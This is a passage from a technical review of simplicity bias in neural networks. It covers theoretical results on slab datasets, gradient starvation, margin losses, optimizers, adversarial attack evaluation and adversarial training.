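Units do not start out so neatly sorted. At first the many noise coordinates largely determine whether a unit is on, and it is on for about half of each kind of example. The linear weight still changes by ηv/2. Apart from sampling error, the slab weight changes by

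(ηv/4)·[P(on | x₂ = +1) − P(on | x₂ = −1)].

The difference in brackets starts tiny because the slab weight is tiny compared with the noise weights combined. It stays tiny because the linear weight soon grows large enough to keep the unit either on at both slab positions or off at both.

After t steps, the linear weight is about tηv/2 and y·f(x) is about tη/4. The proof covers training until just before step 4/η, when y·f(x) is close to 1. At that point the linear weight has size about 2/√k, while the slab weight is at most of order 1/(√(dk)·log d). Ignoring logarithms, the linear weight is larger by a factor of order √d. The noise weights are also small, and the test error shrinks at least polynomially as d grows.

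The cancellation depends on the slab weight starting small. A unit with weights (0.1, 1) on the first two coordinates and none on the noise is on at (1, 1) but off at (1, −1) and (−1, 0). Its average is ¼(1, 1), so its slab weight grows as fast as its linear weight. This fits the experiment where networks initialized with slab-trained weights kept some reliance on slabs. It also suggests how a network can learn slabs when there is no linear coordinate. If a unit with positive v is on slightly more often when the slab coordinate is +1 than when it is −1, its slab weight grows, which widens the difference.

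### How far the proof reaches

The theorem applies only when d is very large. One of its lemmas requires d ≥ exp((8c/η)²), where c is at least 14. With a step size η of 1, d would have to exceed e^12,800, a number with more than 5,500 digits, while the experiments used 50 coordinates. The mechanism identified in the proof could still operate with 50 coordinates, but the theorem's guarantees don't apply at that size.

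It also covers very little training. With a step size of 0.1 there are about 40 steps, each on a fresh batch, whereas the experiments allowed up to 500 passes over the training data. As y·f(x) approaches 1, some examples stop contributing to the gradient before others, and the contributions of the remaining examples may not cancel along the slab. Under the hinge loss, little is left to learn by then. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so a network trained on it could in principle learn the slab later.

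Shah and colleagues remark that the result holds even when the classes are much closer along the linear coordinate than along the slab. This is plausible because the cancellation does not depend on the linear gap, but the proof covers only data with a wider linear gap. In that data, the classes are 2 apart along x₁ and 1 apart along x₂. A boundary at x₁ = 0 has an ℓ2 margin of 1, while the available margin is √5/2 ≈ 1.12, half the distance from (1, 1) to (−1, 0). The network therefore loses only about a tenth of the available margin by ignoring the slab coordinate, even though that coordinate separates the classes perfectly.

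The proof also does not explain the result on MS-(5,7), which has no linear coordinate, because the early gradient nearly cancels along both the 5-slab and 7-slab coordinates.

### Gradient starvation

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) proposed a reason networks do not learn the remaining features. Under the logistic loss (two-class cross-entropy), an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m = y·f(x). This factor is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.007 at m = 5. Once a network classifies an example confidently with one feature, that example contributes little to learning any other.

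They illustrated this with two crescent-shaped classes in the plane and a ReLU network with 500 hidden units. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a line could separate the classes with a margin of 0.1. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization and the Adam optimizer did not restore the curved boundary. This experiment is closer to the proposed explanation of fragility than the LSN theorem is, because the simple feature in the experiment separates the classes only narrowly.

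The accompanying theory concerns extremely wide networks whose weights barely change during training, so that the output is approximately linear in the weights. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel, or lazy, regime. A "feature" in this theory is not an input coordinate. Pezeshki and colleagues take the matrix of derivatives of each training output with respect to each weight, multiply each row by the example's label, and split the result into its singular directions. Each direction is a feature, and its singular value s is the feature's strength. The response z measures how strongly the network's outputs express that feature. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger lowers the trained network's response to j:

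dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0,

where the asterisk marks the value at the optimum of the loss, which includes weight decay. Their Theorem 2 proves that feature 1 starves feature 2 if it is the stronger one (s₁² > s₂²) and the examples mix the two slightly.

Logistic regression on a single positive example, (a, 1), shows how much the response to a feature can fall. The loss includes a weight-decay penalty of 0.005 times the squared length of the weight vector w. At the optimum, the second coordinate contributes 3.33 to the output when a = 0.1, but only 0.52 when a = 3, because the first coordinate then supplies most of the output. Theorem 2 likewise proves only a reduced response. This is a weaker result than that of the randomization tests, in which the classifiers did not respond to complex features at all.

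In the LSN proof, every example counts fully toward the gradient until the end, so starvation doesn't explain why the slab weight stays small there either. Cancellation and starvation could work together, with cancellation delaying the slab and starvation leaving little gradient by the time it could be learned. The Noisy LMS-7 results are hard to reconcile with this account, because the examples that the networks memorized there should have supplied plenty of gradient for learning slabs.

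### Where longer training leads

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, followed training under the logistic loss to its limit. They studied networks with one hidden layer, no bias terms and leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a constant between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. Their analysis uses very small starting weights and gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

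While the weights are small the output is close to zero, all examples count about equally, and each hidden unit develops independently of the others. Its direction depends on the function

G(w) = ½ × the average of y·φ(w·x),

where φ is the activation function. Suppose the training set is linearly separable and symmetric, so that for every x it also contains −x with the opposite label. Then G is linear, and every unit turns to point along the average of y·x or directly away from it. From there the network behaves like one with two hidden units, and it converges to the linear classifier with the largest margin. On such data no network of this kind has a larger margin in parameter space, so simplicity costs nothing by that measure.

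Adding three examples to a linearly separable dataset is enough to break this result. Let w* be the unit vector perpendicular to the best linear boundary, and w⊥ a unit vector at right angles to w*. Lyu and colleagues add the positive examples H·w*, ε·w* + K·w⊥ and ε·w* − K·w⊥, with H and K large and ε small. The first is so far from the boundary that it dominates the average and turns the network's units towards w*. The other two lie only ε from the boundary. The network still converges to this linear boundary, although a bent one would have a larger margin in parameter space.

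The network's input margin is also small. If every original example is at least 1 from the boundary, the available ℓ2 margin is at least (1 + ε)/2, but the network's is at most ε. Longer training does not help, because training converges to this solution. However, without bias terms, a straight boundary has to pass through the origin, and moving it away from the two added points would recover much of the margin. The example therefore does not clearly show that the small margin comes from neglecting a complex feature.

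*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extends the analysis of early training to data of any structure, using the same function G. It proves that a simplicity bias exists but does not specify which features the network learns.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a result about slab-like features in general. They define simplicity bias by whether a network depends on only a few directions in its input, which makes the definition usable even when nobody has labelled the features. Let P project an input onto a small number of directions and P⊥ onto all the others. The network has the bias if two conditions hold:

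- Combining the P part of one input with the P⊥ part of another gives nearly the same output as the first input.
- A separate model trained only on the P⊥ part reaches high accuracy.

The first condition is a form of the randomization test, and the second ensures that the ignored directions contain useful information. Morwani and colleagues also used this idea to build an ensemble in which later networks cannot use the directions that earlier ones relied on.

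The theorem assumes that the coordinates are independent given the label. One coordinate separates the classes linearly, with every example at least γ from zero, where γ ≥ 1. No other coordinate is linearly separable, because each has negative examples at 0 and positive examples at both −1 and +1, but at least one of them still predicts the label perfectly. For an infinitely wide ReLU network trained with cross-entropy, if gradient flow converges and some technical conditions hold, the final output depends only on the linear coordinate, however many other coordinates there are.

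The proof builds on a theorem by Chizat and Bach that such training, if it converges, maximizes the margin in parameter space. Morwani and colleagues showed that the function with that maximum margin does not depend on the slab coordinates. So a network can have the largest possible margin in parameter space and still miss most of the available input margin. For example, a dataset could have one linear coordinate at ±1 and 49 coordinates like x₂ in LSN, with the points spread out very slightly to meet the theorem's conditions. A classifier that uses only the linear coordinate has an ℓ2 margin of about 1, while the available margin is about ½√(4 + 49) ≈ 3.6.

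They also proved a weaker result for the lazy regime, on one specific dataset with γ between 7 and a small multiple of √d. In this setting, the predicted label depends only on the linear coordinate, although the numerical output may still vary with the others. Neither theorem establishes that training converges or how long it would take.

### When a wide margin favours the shortcut

The tendency of cross-entropy to maximize margins can itself cause a model to rely on the wrong feature. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, demonstrated this with a linear model. A shortcut, in their terms, is a feature whose relationship to the label changes between training and use, unlike that of a stable feature. Each of their inputs has 300 coordinates:

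- The first is a shortcut equal to +10 or −10, whose sign matches the label in 90% of training examples.
- The second is the label itself, +1 or −1.
- The other 298 are Gaussian noise.

A model trained on 1,000 examples was tested on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes over the training data, it classified every training example correctly but still scored below 40% on the test set. The training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so the optimizer had not got stuck.

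The model relies on the shortcut because the maximum-margin classifier keeps its weights as small as possible. Producing an output of 1 takes a weight of 1 on the stable coordinate but only 0.1 on the shortcut. The shortcut alone misclassifies the roughly 100 training examples where it points the wrong way, but the model can fit those using their noise. The noise does not help on new data, where the model classified about 90% of examples correctly when the shortcut matched the label and about 30% when it did not.

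Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the stable coordinate when three conditions hold: the shortcut fails on fewer than a tenth of the training examples, there are enough noise coordinates, and the shortcut is large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than there are training examples. If every training example had to have exactly the same value of y·f(x), the model would instead use only the stable coordinate. Puli and colleagues based their alternative losses on this result.

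This resembles noisy LMS-7, but here the shortcut and the stable feature are equally simple, since both need one threshold, and the shortcut is ten times larger. Because the model is linear, training moves towards the widest ℓ2 input margin that any linear classifier can have on the training set, and it does so partly by using the shortcut. Reliance on a shortcut therefore does not by itself imply a small margin.

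### Is the loss to blame?

A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS criticized the paper by Shah and colleagues for attributing simplicity bias to SGD when the cross-entropy loss might be the cause. The reviewer cited work by Jacobsen and colleagues in which a modified loss encouraged networks to learn more than the simplest solution. Shah's team replied by describing further experiments, one on initialization and one with a different loss. The published appendix reports the initialization experiment, but its overview of additional experiments does not list one on the loss.

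Their own theorem uses the hinge loss, which shows that cross-entropy is not necessary. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It analyses a version of LSN with Gaussian clusters in place of points, using the loss −y·f(x). The gradient of this loss does not shrink as the network becomes more confident, so starvation cannot occur. Gradient flow still turned every hidden unit towards the linear coordinate, and the resulting boundary was a straight line.

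The three theorems that compare a linear coordinate with slabs therefore reach the same result under three different losses:

| Result | Loss | Training analysed | Distance between classes, linear : slab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shah and colleagues | Hinge | About 4/η steps | 2 : 1 |
| Morwani and colleagues | Cross-entropy | Limit, if it converges | At least 2 : 1 |
| Vasudeva and colleagues | −y·f(x) | Limit | ω : 1, with ω above a constant |

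In all three, the linear coordinate separates the classes more widely than any single slab does. Simplicity bias explains fragility only if a network prefers a simple feature even when it separates the classes more narrowly than the alternative. The evidence for that case is experimental, such as the experiment on crescents with a margin of 0.1.

### Changing the optimizer

Vasudeva and colleagues found that a different optimizer can change the outcome. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so a weight with a small gradient moves about as far as one with a large gradient. In sign descent, the simplest version, every weight moves by the same amount, and the sign of its gradient determines only the direction. The weak gradient along the slab then moves the weights as far as the strong one along the linear coordinate. On the Gaussian data, half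 the hidden units ended up pointing equally along both coordinates, and the boundary bent around the clusters.

They also trained ResNet-based networks on MNIST-CIFAR images in which the digit matched the label 95% of the time and the photograph always did. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of digit and photograph was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, so Adam reduced the reliance on digits but did not come close to removing it.

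Adam made no difference in Shah and colleagues' experiments, possibly because they rotated their synthetic data. Adam adjusts each coordinate separately, so rotation changes how it behaves, unlike gradient descent. When every coordinate mixes all the features, the linear feature largely determines the sign of each coordinate's gradient, and adjusting coordinates separately no longer favours the slabs. Repeating the LMS experiments with Adam on unrotated data would test this explanation.

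Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared SGD with Muon, an optimizer that makes all the directions in a weight matrix's update equally large. In linear networks that start from small weights, gradient descent learns the directions one at a time, strongest first, and each takes time inversely proportional to its strength. A simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed.

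They then trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits with one added bright pixel whose position also gave the label. The network relied on the digits for longer with SGD than with Muon. By the end of training, the digits still had the stronger influence with SGD, while the pixel did with Muon. When the team made the pixel brighter, the order reversed, and the network trained with Muon was better at recognizing digits without the pixel. Reading the label from one pixel is surely simpler than recognizing a digit, so SGD favored the stronger signal rather than the simpler one. The digits in MNIST-CIFAR are probably both simpler and stronger, and Yunis found that Muon did not help there.

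### Architecture and the order of learning

Valle Pérez and colleagues, who found a simplicity bias in untrained networks, also estimated how likely randomly chosen weights that fit the training set perfectly are to produce each function. According to *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), this probability correlated well with the probability that SGD-based training finds the same function. This suggests that the optimizer plays a minor role in determining which function training finds, at least for the functions they tested.

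*SimBa* (2024), which proposes an architecture for reinforcement learning, lists normalization layers, ReLU units and residual connections as components that encourage simple functions. Paren mentions networks with specialized activation functions that are biased toward complex functions. In the slab experiments, however, changing the activation function or the type of network made no difference. If architecture causes the bias there, the cause must be something all those networks share.

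Another approach predicts the order of learning from statistics of the data. *Position* (2026) summarizes work by Refinetti and colleagues in which networks trained with SGD first learned differences between the class means, then differences in covariance, and then higher-order statistics. This fits LMS-5, where the class means differ only in the linear coordinate.

It may also account for MS-(5,7), where the first statistic that can distinguish the classes is the average fourth power of the coordinate. With the default settings, this average is 0.16 for negative examples and 0.04 for positive ones on a 5-slab coordinate, and 0.08 and 0.11 on a 7-slab coordinate. The difference is about four times as large for the 5-slab coordinate, so a network might learn it first because its signal is stronger rather than because it needs fewer thresholds. Moving the slabs so that the 7-slab coordinate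 had the larger difference would show which matters.

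## How much margin is lost by using only the simple feature

The last step in the explanation is that ignoring predictive features brings the decision boundary closer to the data. On the synthetic datasets, both this effect and the amount of margin lost follow from the geometry of the data.

### The loss on LMS-5

LMS-5 has one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, and along each of them the two classes come within 0.2 of each other. The best classifier that uses only the linear coordinate x₁ thresholds it at zero, which gives an ℓ2 margin of 0.1.

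The randomization results give an upper bound on the trained networks' margin without running an adversarial attack. Lowering x₁ from 0.1 to −0.1 in a positive example, without changing the slab coordinates, gives an input with the linear coordinate of a negative example and the slab coordinates of a positive one. The networks classified inputs of this kind by x₁ in the randomization test, so the prediction changes within 0.2 of the original example. This bound holds even if the networks depend weakly on the slabs in a way the test missed.

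Now consider a classifier that uses every coordinate. Let sᵢ be the distance from coordinate i to its nearest threshold, with a plus sign if the coordinate lies in a positive region and a minus sign if it lies in a negative one. The thresholds of a 5-slab coordinate are at ±0.22 and ±0.66, so a value of 0.44 gives s = 0.22 and a value of 0.05 gives s = −0.17. The classifier outputs the sign of F(x) = s₁ + … + s₅₀. Its margin follows in three steps:

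1. Every coordinate of a positive example is at least 0.1 from a threshold, so F is at least 50 × 0.1 = 5. For a negative example F is at most −5.
2. Moving a coordinate changes its sᵢ by no more than the distance moved. Changing the sign of F therefore takes movements that add up to at least 5 over all the coordinates, which is an ℓ1 change of 5.
3. The Euclidean length of such a change is smallest when the attacker spreads it evenly, and is then 5/√50 = √50 × 0.1 ≈ 0.71.

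The largest margin any classifier can guarantee is about 0.71. Two examples of opposite classes can differ by as little as 0.2 in each of the 50 coordinates, which puts them √50 × 0.2 ≈ 1.41 apart, and the decision boundary must lie within half that distance of at least one of them. The linear-only classifier has about a seventh of that margin.

Shah and colleagues argue more generally that the margin grows as √d for a classifier that uses all d features, but stays constant for one that uses a single feature. Their robust classifier averages one classifier per coordinate. If each of these casts a vote of +1 or −1, an attacker can force a tie by overturning only 25 of the 50 votes, which takes a perturbation of size √25 × 0.1 = 0.5. This margin also grows as √d, but summing each coordinate's signed distance from its decision boundary, instead of its vote, gives a larger one.

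These are worst cases, and a typical example loses less, about half its margin. The average distance to the boundary is 0.55 for the linear-only classifier and about 1.2 for F. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could flip 44% of the linear-only classifier's predictions and none of F's.

### How the loss depends on the norm

If the coordinates are independent given the label, the available margin in each norm has a simple formula in terms of mᵢ, half the gap between the classes along coordinate i. The figures below are for LMS-5 before rotation.

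| Norm | Linear-only margin | Available margin | Formula for the available margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | 0.1 | 5 | Sum of the mᵢ |
| ℓ2 | 0.1 | 0.71 | Square root of the sum of the mᵢ² |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 0.1 | Largest mᵢ |

The linear-only classifier loses no margin in ℓ∞. The attacker can move all 50 coordinates by 0.1 at once, so extra features don't increase the perturbation needed. They would increase it only if their own gaps were wider. If the slabs were 0.2 from their thresholds instead of 0.1, the available ℓ∞ margin would be 0.2.

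For most examples, the linear-only classifier is more robust than F in ℓ∞. Examples often lie far from zero along x₁, but the slabs are so narrow that every point in one is close to an edge. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the linear-only classifier still gets 78% of examples right, while F gets almost none.

Shah and colleagues trained their networks on rotated data, which changes the ℓ∞ comparison again. The linear feature is then a weighted sum of all 50 inputs. For a random rotation, the absolute weights add up to about 5.6, so the linear-only classifier's ℓ∞ margin falls to about 0.1/5.6 ≈ 0.018. F keeps an ℓ∞ margin of at least 0.1, because changing 50 inputs by less than 0.1 each moves a point a Euclidean distance of less than 0.71. An ℓ∞ result on this data therefore means little unless we know whether the data was rotated.

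The loss also depends on the dataset. In LSN, where m is 1 for the linear coordinate and 0.5 for the slab, using only the linear coordinate reduces the ℓ2 margin from 1.12 to 1 but doesn't reduce the ℓ∞ margin. If the linear values were ±0.1 instead of ±1, the ℓ2 margin would fall from 0.51 to 0.1. In noisy LMS-7, the linear coordinate has no gap between the classes, so a network that relies on it has a margin of zero, although the 49 slabs alone would allow 0.7.

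### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single vector that changes a network's predictions on many different inputs when added to them. Shah and colleagues computed universal perturbations in ℓ2 for their trained networks and measured the share of each that lay in the simplest feature. The share was 99.6% on LMS-5, 99.9% on MS-(5,7) and 99.3% on MNIST-CIFAR. On the two synthetic datasets, fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks had essentially the same perturbation. On MNIST-CIFAR, the perturbation for DenseNet121 altered a few pixels of the digit and left the photograph almost untouched.

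The similarity across architectures may explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, because networks that rely on the same feature have the same weak direction. Nearly all of the universal perturbation falls on the feature known to be simplest, which is evidence of simplicity bias. The existence of a universal perturbation is not enough evidence by itself, since Vardi and colleagues proved that such perturbations also exist for data that isn't divided into simple and complex features.

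A fixed shift can lower accuracy further on a 5-slab coordinate than on a linear one. Adding 0.44 to a 5-slab coordinate moves each slab exactly onto its neighbour, which belongs to the other class. Only the rightmost slab, with about 6% of the examples, has no neighbour to its right. A classifier using only this coordinate would therefore fall from 100% accuracy to about 6%. On a linear coordinate, a shift that hurts one class helps the other, so accuracy cannot fall below 50%.

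Shah and colleagues rescaled the perturbations for display and describe their size only as of order 1, whereas a classifier using all the features would withstand perturbations of order √d. Their experiment shows convincingly where the weakness is, but it does not measure a margin.

### A narrow gap between two crescents

In LMS-5, the simple feature separates the classes exactly as widely as each complex one. The crescent experiment in *Gradient Starvation* covers the more troubling case, in which the simple rule has a much smaller margin than the complex one. When there was a straight gap of 0.1 between the two crescents, the network learned a nearly straight boundary through it, although a curved boundary would still have separated them with a wider margin. Its training loss was almost zero and its predictions were confident, so nothing in the training results would have revealed the problem.

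The team trained for 10,000 steps of gradient descent on the full dataset. Changing the architecture or the coordinate system did not restore the boundary's curve, but spectral decoupling, a penalty on large outputs, did. The plotted boundaries are averages over ten runs, each with new data and new starting weights. The plots clearly show that the margin shrank, but we can't tell by how much, because they include no measured distances and averaging can straighten out bends that individual runs had.

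### Measuring a margin without a formula

Attacks give an upper bound on a trained network's margin, which can't be read directly from its weights. Certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation below a given size changes the prediction, give a lower bound.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides gradient-based attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD look for the highest loss within a given perturbation budget. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, which directly estimates the distance to the decision boundary. A fixed-budget attack can also estimate this distance if the experimenter repeats it with different budgets to find the smallest one that changes the prediction.

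Different attacks succeed on different inputs, so the best estimate of an input's distance to the decision boundary is the smallest successful perturbation that any of them finds. The share of inputs whose distance exceeds ε is the robust accuracy at budget ε. Plotted against ε, this share starts to fall at the dataset's margin, and the area under the curve is the average distance, counting misclassified inputs as zero. For the linear-only classifier on LMS-5, the curve stays at 100% up to 0.1 and then drops in a straight line to zero at 1, so the area is 0.55.

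The full distribution of distances is more useful than the smallest distance, which depends on a single example and on how well the attack worked on it. *Gradient Starvation* plots this distribution, measured with PGD, for a convolutional network that classifies cats and dogs. Spectral decoupling shifted the distribution towards larger distances.

Finding how much margin a classifier loses requires comparing its measured margin with the available margin. For a finite dataset, the available margin is half the distance between the two closest examples with different labels, because a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example achieves it. For photographs this is a generous estimate, since such a classifier does poorly on new images. On a sample from LMS-5 it is also higher than 0.71, because the sample is unlikely to contain two examples with different labels that are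 as close as possible in all 50 coordinates.

The simplest certificate uses the argument that gave F its margin. If the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, the boundary is at least |f(x)|/L away. For a network with one hidden layer, summing |vⱼ| times the length of wⱼ over the hidden units gives a valid L, but often a loose one. For example, a ReLU network can represent f(x) = x₁ with two units, as max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₁). The sum is L = 2, which certifies a margin of 0.05 where the true margin is 0.1. Finding the exact margin requires checking the regions where the network is linear, and their number grows quickly with the number of units.

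### How attacks overstate the margin

A weak attack misses nearby points on the other side of the boundary, which makes the margin look wider than it is. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks against nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. An attack scored 100% if, on every image, it matched the smallest perturbation found by any attack. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm, the best attacks scored 92.9%. No attack scored 100% in any norm, which is a good reason to combine several attacks.

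The implementation mattered as much as the choice of attack. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% in ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 with the original code but 26% with the version in the ART software library. ART restarted the attack five times by default instead of once, which used up the allowed passes before the attack had tried smaller budgets. On ImageNet in ℓ2, the original code scored 36.2%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 95.9%. Those two versions used different losses by default. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, advises users to audit an implementation before relying on it.

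Even a well-implemented attack can fail if the gradient is uninformative, a problem known as gradient masking. The voting classifier for LMS-5 is an extreme case because its output is constant except where a vote changes. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. An experimenter might conclude that the margin is far larger than its true value of 0.5.

Trained networks can have a milder form of this problem. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes small ballot-reading networks that were so confident that rounding errors turned their gradients into zeros. It corrects this by changing the attacker's loss. The same could happen to networks trained long enough on cleanly separated data such as LMS-5. The logistic gradient contains the factor 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m = y·f(x). If a program computes this factor as one minus the predicted probability in single precision,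 it rounds to zero once m passes about 17. Shah and colleagues stopped training when the loss fell below 0.01, which corresponds to m of about 4.6, so their gradients were small but usable. Attacking f(x) instead of the loss avoids the problem.

These errors could bias a comparison between networks. A network that uses one linear coordinate is easy to attack because the gradient points straight at the boundary. The output of a network that combines many slabs rises and falls many times, so an attack is more likely to get stuck. A weak attack would therefore exaggerate how much a remedy increases the margin by making a network use complex features.

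Several checks are common in current practice:

- **Use different kinds of attack.** *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes that defences that mask gradients often fail against attacks that need no gradients, perturbations made for another network, or attacks designed for that particular defence.
- **Raise the budget.** Accuracy should eventually fall to zero. *Keep It Real* (2025) treats failure at large budgets as a sign that robustness at small ones is more likely to be real.
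- **Replace the gradient with random noise.** If the attack does about as well, as it did for one defence in *Keep It Real*, the gradient was not guiding it.
- **Restart and keep the worst result for each input.** Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, did this with three restarts of a 20-step PGD attack on small images of clothing.

Durgule also recorded how the loss and the gradient's direction changed during attacks. Both looked similar for adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies, so an attack that appears to run smoothly is a poor indicator of how robust the network is. According to the literature review *Auto-ART* (2026), the field still has no unified procedure for handling gradient masking in every setting.

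Synthetic data also lets an experimenter test an attack before using it on a network trained on LMS-5. The experimenter can first run the attack on the linear-only classifier and F, whose guaranteed margins are 0.1 and 0.71. If the distances it finds are much larger than the exact distances for these two classifiers, the attack is not ready to use on a network.

### When no simple classifier is robust

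A classifier may have a small margin because no classifier of the kind being trained is robust, rather than because training is biased. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, distinguishes three reasons why robust classifiers might be harder to obtain than accurate ones: they may take more data to learn, they may take more computation to learn, or they may have to be more complex. He proved that the third is possible by constructing two classification tasks.

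In the first task, each of n coordinates equals the label y (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The simple classifiers are the linear ones, such as the sign of the sum of the coordinates. With n = 10,000, this sum averages 200 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 100, so its sign matches the label about 97.7% of the time. Random noise of up to 0.5 per coordinate mostly cancels out in the sum and barely changes the accuracy. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can shift the sum by 5,000 and flip practically every prediction.

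Using fewer coordinates makes the classifier harder to attack but less accurate. A classifier that uses a single coordinate is immune to this attacker but only 51% accurate. Nakkiran proved that some trade-off of this kind holds for every linear classifier whose weights are all 0 or 1. He also proved that an attacker can make any linear classifier misclassify at least a fixed share of inputs, however large n is. The task itself doesn't require a trade-off, because rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding them up undoes the attack completely and keeps accuracy at 97.7%.

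Rounding adds only a little complexity, so Nakkiran built a second task that adds far more. The input contains a string z of n bits, and the label is g(z), where g is a function that no algorithm can predict noticeably better than guessing without taking exponential time. One extra coordinate equals ε·g(z), so a classifier can get every label right by reading that coordinate. An attacker with a budget of ε can erase it, and the classifier then has to compute g from the bits. Nakkiran calls the extra coordinate an "easy but fragile" feature. In the full version of the task, he spread it over many coordinates so that none stands out and the simple classifier also withstands random noise.

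This resembles the simplicity-bias explanation because in both, a simple feature with a narrow gap gives perfect accuracy but a small margin. But Nakkiran's theorems describe what a class of classifiers can do, however someone chooses among them, so they don't cover the effects of training. He mentions that SGD might find networks too simple to be robust even when robust networks exist, but doesn't investigate this.

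LMS-5 lets us tell the two apart. No linear classifier has an ℓ2 margin above 0.1 on it, which is a limit of Nakkiran's kind, but the networks were not restricted to linear functions. As a function of its coordinate, the signed distance for a 5-slab feature is a zigzag with three bends, at 0 and ±0.44, and each bend takes one ReLU unit. Two more units supply the linear part for all the coordinates together. A network with one hidden layer can therefore compute F exactly with 3 × 49 + 2 = 149 units. Rotating the data does not change this, because each unit can take any weighted sum of the inputs.

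The smallest networks in the experiments had 100 hidden units, enough to combine the linear coordinate with 32 of the slabs and reach a margin of √33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.57. In the test with 249 complex features, the network had 2,000 units. If those features were 5-slabs, 749 units would have been enough for the full available margin of √250 × 0.1 ≈ 1.58. The network instead relied on the linear coordinate alone, which allows a margin of only 0.1. Its size therefore cannot explain the small margin. The difficulty of learning a slab cannot explain it either, because networks of the same kind learned the slabs once the linear coordinate was gone.

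## How far adversarial training widens the margin

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that minimize the average worst-case loss within a budget ε. For a training input x with label y, that loss is

max L(x′, y; θ), taken over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Adversarial training is an obvious remedy to try when simplicity bias has narrowed the margin. If a network relies on a feature that separates the classes by less than 2ε, the attacker can push some examples across the boundary, and the loss on those examples stays high. The network can lower this loss by using a feature that separates the classes more widely or by combining several features.

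A network trained against perturbations of size up to ε can reach a low loss with a margin only slightly larger than ε, even if a much wider one is available. In experiments, the gain tends to end near this training budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) reports results for an MNIST network trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The network classified 91% of attacked digits correctly at 0.3 but only 15% at 0.4. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 fell from 53% at 8/255 to 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255. *MMA Training* (2018) proves that training with a fixed budget maximizes a lower or an upper bound on the margins, and proposes matching the budget to each data point's margin instead.

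To test whether adversarial training overcomes simplicity bias, an experimenter needs a perturbation budget large enough to make the simple features unreliable but not the complex ones.

### Ten narrow slabs and ten wide ones

Shah and colleagues designed AdvMS-(5,7) for this purpose. Each input has 20 coordinates, ten of them 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs. The slabs in a 5-slab coordinate are 0.32 wide with gaps of 0.1 between them, which puts the thresholds 0.05 from the nearest points. Those in a 7-slab coordinate are 0.03 wide with gaps of 0.3, which puts the thresholds 0.15 away. In LMS-5 and MS-(5,7), all the gaps were the same. In AdvMS-(5,7), the simple features separate the classes by a smaller margin than the complex ones do, which is the case that matters most for explaining fragility.

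Shah and colleagues report an ℓ2 margin of 0.30 for the best classifier that uses only the 5-slabs and 0.62 for the best one that uses all 20 coordinates. Both figures are higher than any classifier can guarantee. By the formula used for LMS-5, the largest possible margins are √(10 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.16 for the 5-slabs and √(10 × 0.05² + 10 × 0.15²) = 0.50 for all 20 coordinates. A classifier that uses only the 7-slabs, the more complex features, can reach 0.47, so they provide nearly all of the available margin.

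As with LMS-5, the margin measured on a finite sample would be larger than the guaranteed margin. The training set had 6,000 points. For a sample of that size drawn by the published recipe, the measured margin is half the distance between the closest two points with opposite labels, and it can be estimated from the distribution of distances along each coordinate.

| Features used | Guaranteed margin | Margin stated by Shah and colleagues | Half the closest opposite pair among 6,000 points (estimate) |
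| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten 5-slabs | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All 20 coordinates | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The stated figures match neither calculation, and Shah and colleagues do not explain how they calculated them. A much larger sample would bring the estimates down towards the stated figures, so those figures may have been measured on a finite sample, but probably not on the 6,000 training points.

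The team trained fully connected networks with two layers of 200 or 1,000 units for 4,000 passes over the data and generated the ℓ2 perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD).

| Units per layer | Budgets with 100% robust accuracy | Budgets at which training failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | Up to 0.10 | From 0.20 |
| 1,000 | Up to 0.25 | From 0.30 |

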